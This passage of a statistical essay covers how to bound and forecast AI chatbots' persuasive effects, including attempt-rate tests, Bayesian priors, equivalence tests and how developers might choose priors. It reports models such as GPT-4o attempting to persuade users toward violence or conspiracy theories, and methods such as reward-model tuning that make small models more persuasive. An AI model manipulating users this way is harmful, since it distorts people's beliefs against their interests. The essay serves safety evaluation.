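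Data from ordinary use avoid part of the problem, because researchers don't have to induce the harm. The same study found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. With 1.5 million conversations, the chance error in that rate is tiny. However, the study had no comparison group, and it mainly measured the potential for harm, since the transcripts seldom show what users went on to believe or do.

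### Counting attempts instead of effects

Testers can run much larger samples if no person takes part. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at FAR.AI and several universities, introduced a test in which one model is told to persuade, a second plays the user and a third judges whether each message attempts to persuade. An attempt counts whether or not it would work. The test covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories, including 100 that are clearly harmful, such as violence against strangers.

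GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 harmful topics. When the researchers directly asked it to help with the same acts, it refused every time. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in about 30% of cases.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade people on these topics close to 0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time with low reasoning and about 25% with high reasoning, so a claim about attempts has to specify both the model and the reasoning setting. FAR.AI thinks Gemini 3 Pro is probably also more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the odds of belief change roughly doubled in Google DeepMind's experiment, though the difference was not significant.

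A score of zero on this test still needs an upper bound. In a March 2026 run of Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public version of the test, OpenAI's o4-mini attempted persuasion on none of the 100 harmful topics, Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 and GPT-4.1 on 10. The exact upper bounds on their attempt rates are 3%, 7.6% and about 16%. The o4-mini result is excellent, but still compatible with an attempt on 1 topic in 34.

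More tests would be cheap. The three runs of 600 conversations each cost about $16 in total, so 30,000 conversations would cost less than $300. The same number of conversations with people would cost about $72,000 at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific.

However, 30,000 conversations are not necessarily 30,000 independent trials. If a tester ran each of the 100 topics 300 times and the model always behaved the same way on a given topic, the repeats would leave the bound at 3%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between conversations on the same topic would reduce the effective number of trials to about 970, for a bound of roughly 0.3%. For the same number of conversations, adding new topics therefore lowers the bound more than repeating old ones.

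The judge's mistakes also affect the bound. On a sample that included many hard cases, the judge agreed with human raters 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on harmful topics. If it catches only 80% of attempts, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. False alarms are less of a problem, because people can reread the few conversations it flags.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the size of existing safety tests with the size needed to put a bound on rare failures. A model that gives harmful answers 1 time in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts in one well-known test 59% of the time. A model that fails half as often would do so 77% of the time, so a perfect score barely helps to tell the two apart. Kaur concludes that current tests are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

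*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. The method estimates the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the largest of these probabilities, which grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. This is useful for finding problems before release, but a forecast depends on the trend continuing, whereas an exact binomial bound depends only on the trials being independent and representative.

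### Combining attempts with effects

A developer can bound how often the model causes a large shift by multiplying a bound on how often it tries to persuade by a bound on how often an attempt causes such a shift. If each bound has an error rate of 2.5%, the product has an error rate of at most 5%.

Suppose a model makes no attempts in 3,400 independent automated tests. The 97.5% upper bound on its attempt rate is then 3.7/3,400, or about 0.11%. In the first conspiracy experiment, with roughly 550 people in the promotion group, the corresponding bound on the share who moved at least 40 points is about 9%. Multiplying the two bounds gives just under 1 in 10,000. Testing that limit directly would take 30,000 people.

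The saving depends on two assumptions. The first is that when the new model fails to refuse, it is no more persuasive than GPT-4o was. This is doubtful because Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 moved people considerably further. A developer should measure how persuasive its own model is in an experiment where the model does comply and participants get a thorough correction afterwards. The second assumption is that the automated requests resemble those of real users. Safeguards can fail when people deliberately try to get round them, and a bound from ordinary requests does not cover those attempts.

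## Bayesian bounds: what seven tested models say about the next one

AI companies release models faster than researchers can test them on people, so developers may have to judge a new model partly by experiments on older ones. Bayesian statistics offers a way to do this. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they know about an effect before an experiment, and combines it with the data to get a posterior, which describes what they know afterwards. The analyst can use results from tested models to forecast an untested model's effect, then use that forecast as the prior when the new model is tested.

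### Seven models in two experiments

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le compared seven models from four companies, with 19,145 participants in total. They tested four models on 12,988 people in August 2025 and four on 6,157 people that November, including Grok 4 both times.

The chatbots argued about two US policies: raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In August, they always argued against the wage increase and for the lower tuition. In November, they argued against whatever view the participant already held.

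The table shows how much each chatbot increased the share of people on its side, in percentage points compared with a control group.

| Model | Tested in | Against a higher minimum wage (95% interval) | For lower tuition (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 16.2 (13.2 to 19.2) | 31.4 (26.9 to 35.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 15.9 (13.6 to 18.2) | 22.4 (19.8 to 25.1) |
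| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 14.1 (11.8 to 16.4) | 20.9 (18.4 to 23.3) |
| GPT-5 | November | 14.0 (11.0 to 17.0) | 22.5 (18.0 to 27.0) |
| Gemini 3 | November | 13.4 (10.4 to 16.3) | 25.2 (20.8 to 29.6) |
| Grok 4 | August | 12.7 (10.6 to 14.8) | 18.8 (16.2 to 21.4) |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 11.7 (9.5 to 13.9) | 19.0 (16.4 to 21.6) |
| Grok 4 | November | 10.2 (7.2 to 13.3) | 19.1 (14.8 to 23.5) |

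Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. Averaged over both policies and both directions of argument, the November effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95% interval 8.7 to 28.6), 15.6 for GPT-5 (9.9 to 21.3), 14.7 for Gemini 3 (6.5 to 23.0) and 11.8 for Grok 4 (5.9 to 17.8).

These intervals are wide because the effects vary so much with the policy and the direction of persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of lower tuition by 31.4 points but supporters by only 7.1. The overlap between the intervals is only weak evidence against the ranking, because the same arguments tended to be easy or hard for every model. Grok came last in all four combinations of policy and direction, and Claude came first in three.

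### Forecasting an eighth model

The minimum wage results are the easiest to combine across the two experiments because the two groups of participants were fairly similar. In August, participants already favoured the increase, rating it 4.15 out of 5 on average, and in November only people who favoured it heard the case against it.

Let yᵢ be the measured effect of model i, sᵢ its standard error and θᵢ its true effect. A hierarchical model describes the results at two levels:

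- Measurement: yᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, sᵢ²)
- Population of models: θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

μ is the average effect of models of this kind, and τ is the standard deviation of effects between models. The forecast treats the effect of an untested eighth model as one more draw from the second distribution.

Suppose first that the experiments measured each model perfectly. If we knew μ and τ, 95% of new models would fall below μ + 1.645τ. But we have to estimate μ from seven models, which adds τ²/7 to the variance of the forecast and raises the multiplier to 1.645 × √(1 + 1/7), or 1.76. We also have to estimate τ, so we replace 1.645 with 1.943, from the t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom. This gives:

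upper bound = mean + 1.943 × √(1 + 1/7) × SD ≈ mean + 2.1 × SD

A Bayesian analysis with a standard uninformative prior (flat in μ and log τ) gives exactly the same bound. The multiplier falls from 3.4 with three models to 2.6 with four and 1.8 with twenty.

Weighting Grok's two results by their precision gives 11.9 points. The seven models then have a mean of 13.9 and a standard deviation of 1.75, so the bound for the eighth is 13.9 + 2.08 × 1.75, or about 17.5 points.

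Part of that spread comes from measurement error, since the standard errors range from 0.9 to 1.5 points. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance leaves a τ of about 1.2 and lowers the bound to about 16.4. This subtracts slightly too much, because models in the same experiment share a control group, whose chance errors don't add to the spread between them. The cautious choice is to treat all the spread as real differences between models.

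A developer couldn't use this forecast to certify that the eighth model's effect is below a margin of 5 points, because under the same assumptions the chance of that is well under 1%. The forecast therefore supports presuming, as an assurance test does, that an untested model is persuasive.

### Models that are not independent draws

Seven models from four companies provide less information than seven unrelated models, because a company tends to reuse its data and training methods. Averaging each company's models gives four results, with a mean of 13.6 points and a standard deviation of 1.8. Adding 2.6 standard deviations to the mean gives a bound of about 18.3 points for the average model from a fifth company.

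The normal distribution also fails if some models refuse. The chatbots in these experiments almost always cooperated, and in November only one conversation included a refusal, by Claude. But among the four newer models that Costello and colleagues asked to promote conspiracy theories, three raised belief by 16 to 23 points while GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14. Applying the same formula to those four results gives a bound of 57 points, far above any effect they observed. GPT-5.2's refusals inflate the standard deviation, so compliance and persuasiveness need separate forecasts.

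The subject makes more difference than either problem. The bound of 17.5 points applies only to arguments against a higher minimum wage, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on tuition, 31.4 points, is far above it. A bound for politics in general would require a third level in the model for differences between subjects, and two policies are too few to estimate those differences well.

### Whether the next model resembles the last ones

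The forecast also assumes that the order of release doesn't matter, so the eighth model is no more likely to be the most persuasive of the eight than any of the first seven. This assumption, called exchangeability, is doubtful for a technology that companies are trying to improve.

Grok 4 was tested in both August and November, which allows a rough check. On the minimum wage, it scored 2.5 points lower in November, either by chance or because the participants differed. The other companies' newer models scored 0.6 points higher on average than their older ones, a gain of about 3 points relative to Grok, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 6.

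Claude models also seem to have become more persuasive. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for lower tuition by about 13 points, no more than a video did. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised it by 22.4 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. Differences between the experiments may explain part of the increase, but a forecast based only on the older model would probably have underestimated Claude Sonnet 4's effect.

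The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* helps explain where such changes come from. It covered 19 models and 76,977 responses. The researchers originally reported that second figure as the number of participants, but corrected the error in February 2026.

Training a model with ten times as much computing power adds an estimated 1.59 points to its persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The study compared this with the effect of post-training, the tuning developers do after a model has learned from its main body of text. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the two were about the same size. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive.

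*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that this gap exceeds the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. That predicted gain is 3.19 points, but doubling the interval for a tenfold increase gives a range of about 2.1 to 4.3, so the data don't clearly show that the gap is larger. For forecasting, it matters more that a developer can make a model much more persuasive without making it bigger, and that outsiders may not notice.

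The researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had tuned themselves. The estimate was again imprecise, at 0.32 points for each tenfold increase in size with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so size could matter as much for these models as it did across the whole study.

We can use the same data to test a forecast. Suppose a developer had results for the older GPT-4o (8.6 points), Grok-3 (9.1) and GPT-4.5 (10.5), and wanted a bound for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The mean is 9.4 and the standard deviation is 1.0, so with the multiplier for three models the bound is 12.7. The new version's result, 11.8, is below that bound. But a developer that used a multiplier of 1.645, as if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, would have set the bound at 11.0, which is too low.

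Even the wider bound would not cover deliberate misuse. The researchers estimated that they could reach 15.9 points by combining the most effective models, instructions, personalisation and tuning. One of their methods was a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which of at least 12 possible replies will be most persuasive. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A forecast for a model as released therefore doesn't apply to versions that other people modify.

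### Different instructions can reverse the ranking

A forecast also depends on how well researchers bring out each model's abilities. In the *Science* study, telling models to focus on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies and increased the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

Chen, Kalla and Le gave newer models the instruction that had worked best in earlier research and found no overall advantage. In November, compared with plain instructions, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. This moved GPT-5 from the most persuasive of the four models to the least.

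The researchers suggest that GPT-5 did well with plain instructions because it often urged people to take concrete steps, such as calling a representative. Of the ten tactics they examined, this one had the strongest association with attitude change, while citing sources and numbers had almost none. They did not assign tactics at random, so a chatbot may have suggested action to people it had already persuaded.

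Averaging the two sets of instructions, as in the table above, understates what someone could achieve by choosing the better one for each model. To bound misuse, a developer should try several sets of instructions and forecast from the most effective one. A second experiment with only the best instructions would remove the upward bias from picking the highest result.

### The probability that an effect is below the margin

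A developer that has tested its own model can calculate the posterior probability that the effect is below the margin, which neither a p-value nor a confidence interval provides.

Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the experiment produces an estimate d with standard error SE. The posterior is then also normal:

- Posterior mean = (m₀/s₀² + d/SE²) / (1/s₀² + 1/SE²)
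- Posterior SD = 1 / √(1/s₀² + 1/SE²)
- Probability that the effect is below Δ = Φ((Δ − posterior mean) / posterior SD)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, weighted toward the more precise of the two.

For example, Kalla's experiment with a covert chatbot estimated an effect of 0.034 SD. If we assume a standard error of 0.03 and use a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally likely beforehand, the posterior mean is 0.034 and the posterior SD is 0.03. The probability that the effect is below 0.10 SD is then Φ(2.2), or 99%, and the probability that it is below 0.05 SD is Φ(0.53), or 70%.

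A sceptic might centre the prior on 0.36 SD, the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation in the same experiment. With a standard deviation of 0.15, this prior gives a 4% chance of an effect below 0.10. After seeing the data, the sceptic would have a posterior mean of 0.047 and a standard deviation of 0.029, with a 97% chance of an effect below 0.10 and a 55% chance of one below 0.05.

Switching between these priors changes the probability by about 2 percentage points for a margin of 0.10 and by 15 for a margin of 0.05. The prior matters most when the estimate is close to the margin, because a small shift in the posterior then moves a lot of probability across the margin.

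The prior also matters more in a small experiment. If the standard error were 0.10, the probability of an effect below 0.10 would be 75% with the flat prior and 34% with the sceptical one.

With a flat prior, requiring a 95% posterior probability that the effect is below the margin is the same as requiring the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound to be below it. The Bayesian version lets a developer state the result more naturally but adds no evidence. Any real difference between the Bayesian and frequentist answers must come from the prior.

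### Regions of practical equivalence

A second Bayesian method compares the highest density interval (HDI) with the region of practical equivalence (ROPE), such as −0.10 to 0.10 SD. The HDI is the narrowest interval that contains a given share of the posterior, usually 95%.

*Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values* (2018) describes the psychologist John Kruschke's decision rule, which compares the highest density interval (HDI) with the region of practical equivalence (ROPE). If the whole HDI lies inside the ROPE, researchers accept that the effect is practically zero. They reject that conclusion if the whole HDI lies outside the ROPE, and otherwise they make no decision.

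With the flat prior, the 95% HDI in the example runs from −0.025 to 0.093 SD. It lies inside a region of ±0.10, so the chatbot passes. With the sceptical prior, the HDI runs from −0.011 to 0.104 and crosses the limit, so there is no decision. This happens even though only 3.5% of the probability lies above 0.10, because a 95% HDI leaves just 2.5% above its upper end.

The rule is therefore stricter than TOST with a 90% interval. With a flat prior, it matches the 95% interval that the EMA's draft guideline calls for. With a region of ±0.05, neither prior leads to a decision.

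Kruschke's rule does not make the margin easier to choose. He notes that setting a ROPE's limits involves considerations like those for setting the thresholds of p-values and Bayes factors.

### Bayes factors for an interval

A Bayes factor measures how much the data change the odds between two hypotheses. Morey and Rouder (2011) adapted it to compare effects inside the margin with effects outside it. If P₀ is the prior probability that the effect is inside the margin and P₁ is the posterior probability, then:

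Bayes factor = [P₁ / (1 − P₁)] / [P₀ / (1 − P₀)]

A Bayes factor of 10 means the odds of a negligible effect are ten times what they were before the data. Researchers often declare equivalence when the Bayes factor exceeds 3 or 10.

This can be misleading for a safety claim, because strong evidence for an unlikely hypothesis may still leave it uncertain. With the sceptical prior, the probability that the effect lies within ±0.05 SD rises from 1.6% to only 55%, even though the Bayes factor is about 73, far above either threshold. With a margin of ±0.10 SD, the Bayes factor is about 660 and the posterior probability is 97%.

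*Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) points out that the two methods are closely related, although researchers have treated them as distinct. Both can use the same posterior, but a Bayes factor divides the posterior odds by the prior odds. Anyone who reads it as the probability that a model is safe will therefore be overconfident whenever a negligible effect was unlikely to begin with.

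The threshold should therefore depend on the prior and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Campbell and Gustafson (2021) give the formula in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*. If the prior probability of a negligible effect is q, and clearing a harmful product is k times as bad as failing a harmless one, the best threshold is k(1 − q)/q.

If k is 19, the sceptic's threshold is about 450 with a margin of ±0.10, and the chatbot passes. With a margin of ±0.05, the threshold rises to about 1,150 and the chatbot fails. These thresholds amount to requiring a posterior probability of 95%, which is much easier to explain to the public.

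### The dispute over which method is best

Psychologists and statisticians disagree about whether Bayes factors are better than TOST. In *Decisions about equivalence* (2023), Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared TOST, the HDI–ROPE rule and interval Bayes factors using simulated data. They recommended Bayes factors because the other two methods often failed to recognise negligible effects in small samples.

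Campbell and Gustafson suspected that Bayes factors had done better only because the usual thresholds are lenient. They adjusted the Bayesian methods so that each had the same maximum chance of wrongly declaring equivalence, then repeated the simulation with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 scenarios. After the adjustment, the Bayes factor, the HDI–ROPE rule and the most powerful ordinary equivalence test had nearly identical success rates in almost every scenario, and TOST fell behind only when the sample or the margin was small.

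Keeping the false-clearance rate at 5% required a Bayes factor threshold anywhere from 4 to 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior. With the usual thresholds of 3 and 10, Linde and colleagues had found false-clearance rates above 60% for a margin of 0.1 SD.

The simulations in the earlier example used a broad default prior centred on zero, which puts only 4.5% of its probability within ±0.05 SD. Because the prior odds are so low, a Bayes factor of 10 requires only a 32% posterior probability that the effect is within that range. If the true effect were exactly 0.05 SD and the standard error 0.03, a chatbot would pass about two times in three.

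In their reply, *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024), Linde and colleagues accept that the methods can perform alike after such adjustments, but argue that this has "little bearing" on practice, where researchers use typical thresholds.

They are right that a method's performance in practice depends on the thresholds people use. For a safety certificate, however, this is a reason to avoid the typical Bayes factor thresholds. Linde and colleagues wanted a good classifier, and according to Campbell and Gustafson they seem to want an effect exactly at the margin to pass about half the time. A regulator would hardly accept that pass rate for a product on the edge of being harmful.

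The ordinary test that Campbell and Gustafson recommend for very small samples is more powerful than TOST, but it also has a weakness. Like the Hauck and Anderson method that Schuirmann rejected, it can pass any study whose estimate is close enough to zero, however imprecise the study is. In the example with a margin of 0.05 SD and a standard error of 0.03, a chatbot passes this test if its estimate is within 0.0074 of zero, while TOST requires an estimate within 0.0007. TOST is therefore safer for certificates.

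Campbell and Gustafson also describe what happened when many sports scientists adopted a method before understanding its error rates. They used magnitude-based inference, which its inventors presented as philosophically and statistically distinct from existing methods, and drew unreliable conclusions until other researchers worked out how often it gave wrong answers.

### Who should choose the prior

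A developer that certifies its own product has an interest in choosing a prior that favors small effects. Suppose it argues that its chatbot is designed to be neutral and therefore chooses a prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 SD. With the same estimate of 0.034 and standard error of 0.03, the probability of an effect below 0.05 rises from 70% to 99%.

The prior has 2.25 times as much weight as the data in this result, as if the developer had already run an experiment with 5,000 people per group and found no effect. Before the experiment, the developer was 99.4% sure that the effect was below 0.05, and the data lowered that to 99%. Reporting only the final 99% would hide how much it depends on the prior.

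One safeguard is to report how favourable the prior has to be for the chatbot to pass. If the prior is centred on zero, its standard deviation must be at most 0.028 to give a 95% probability, after the experiment, that the effect is below 0.05 SD. Anyone who held that prior would have been 96% sure before the experiment, so the data would have added no support for the claim.

The result is much more robust for a margin of 0.10. A sceptic with a prior standard deviation of 0.15 would need to expect an average effect of more than 0.49 SD to end up below 95%. That is well above the effect of the open conversation.

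Medical regulators have long dealt with companies that want to use favourable priors. The FDA's 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices advises companies to agree on the prior with the agency before the trial. It also asks them to simulate the trial and report how often a device that is unsafe or doesn't work would be approved. If that happens too often, the company may have to give the prior less weight. The agency's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials of drugs also expects companies to simulate how Bayesian designs perform.

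AI developers could follow the same procedure, with an auditor or regulator approving the prior and the simulations before the experiment. They could also report results with both a flat prior and a sceptical one, and claim that the effect is below the margin only if the result passes the test with both. The sceptical prior would need to be public and the same for every company, because otherwise a developer could choose a weakly sceptical one.

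A prior based on results from earlier models can also mislead, even though it may seem more neutral. The forecast for an eighth model arguing against the minimum wage has a mean of 13.9 points and a standard deviation of about 1.9. Suppose a small experiment then finds an effect of 8 points with a standard error of 3. With a flat prior, the upper bound is 12.9 points. With the forecast as a normal prior, it is 14.9 points, so a low estimate that a small study produces by chance is less reassuring.

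If the small experiment instead found 20 points, the forecast would lower the upper bound from 24.9 to 18.2. That would be reasonable if the new model resembled the old ones, but it would hide a real jump in persuasiveness, when a warning is most needed. A developer can guard against this by using the forecast only when it raises the bound and otherwise relying on the new model's own data.
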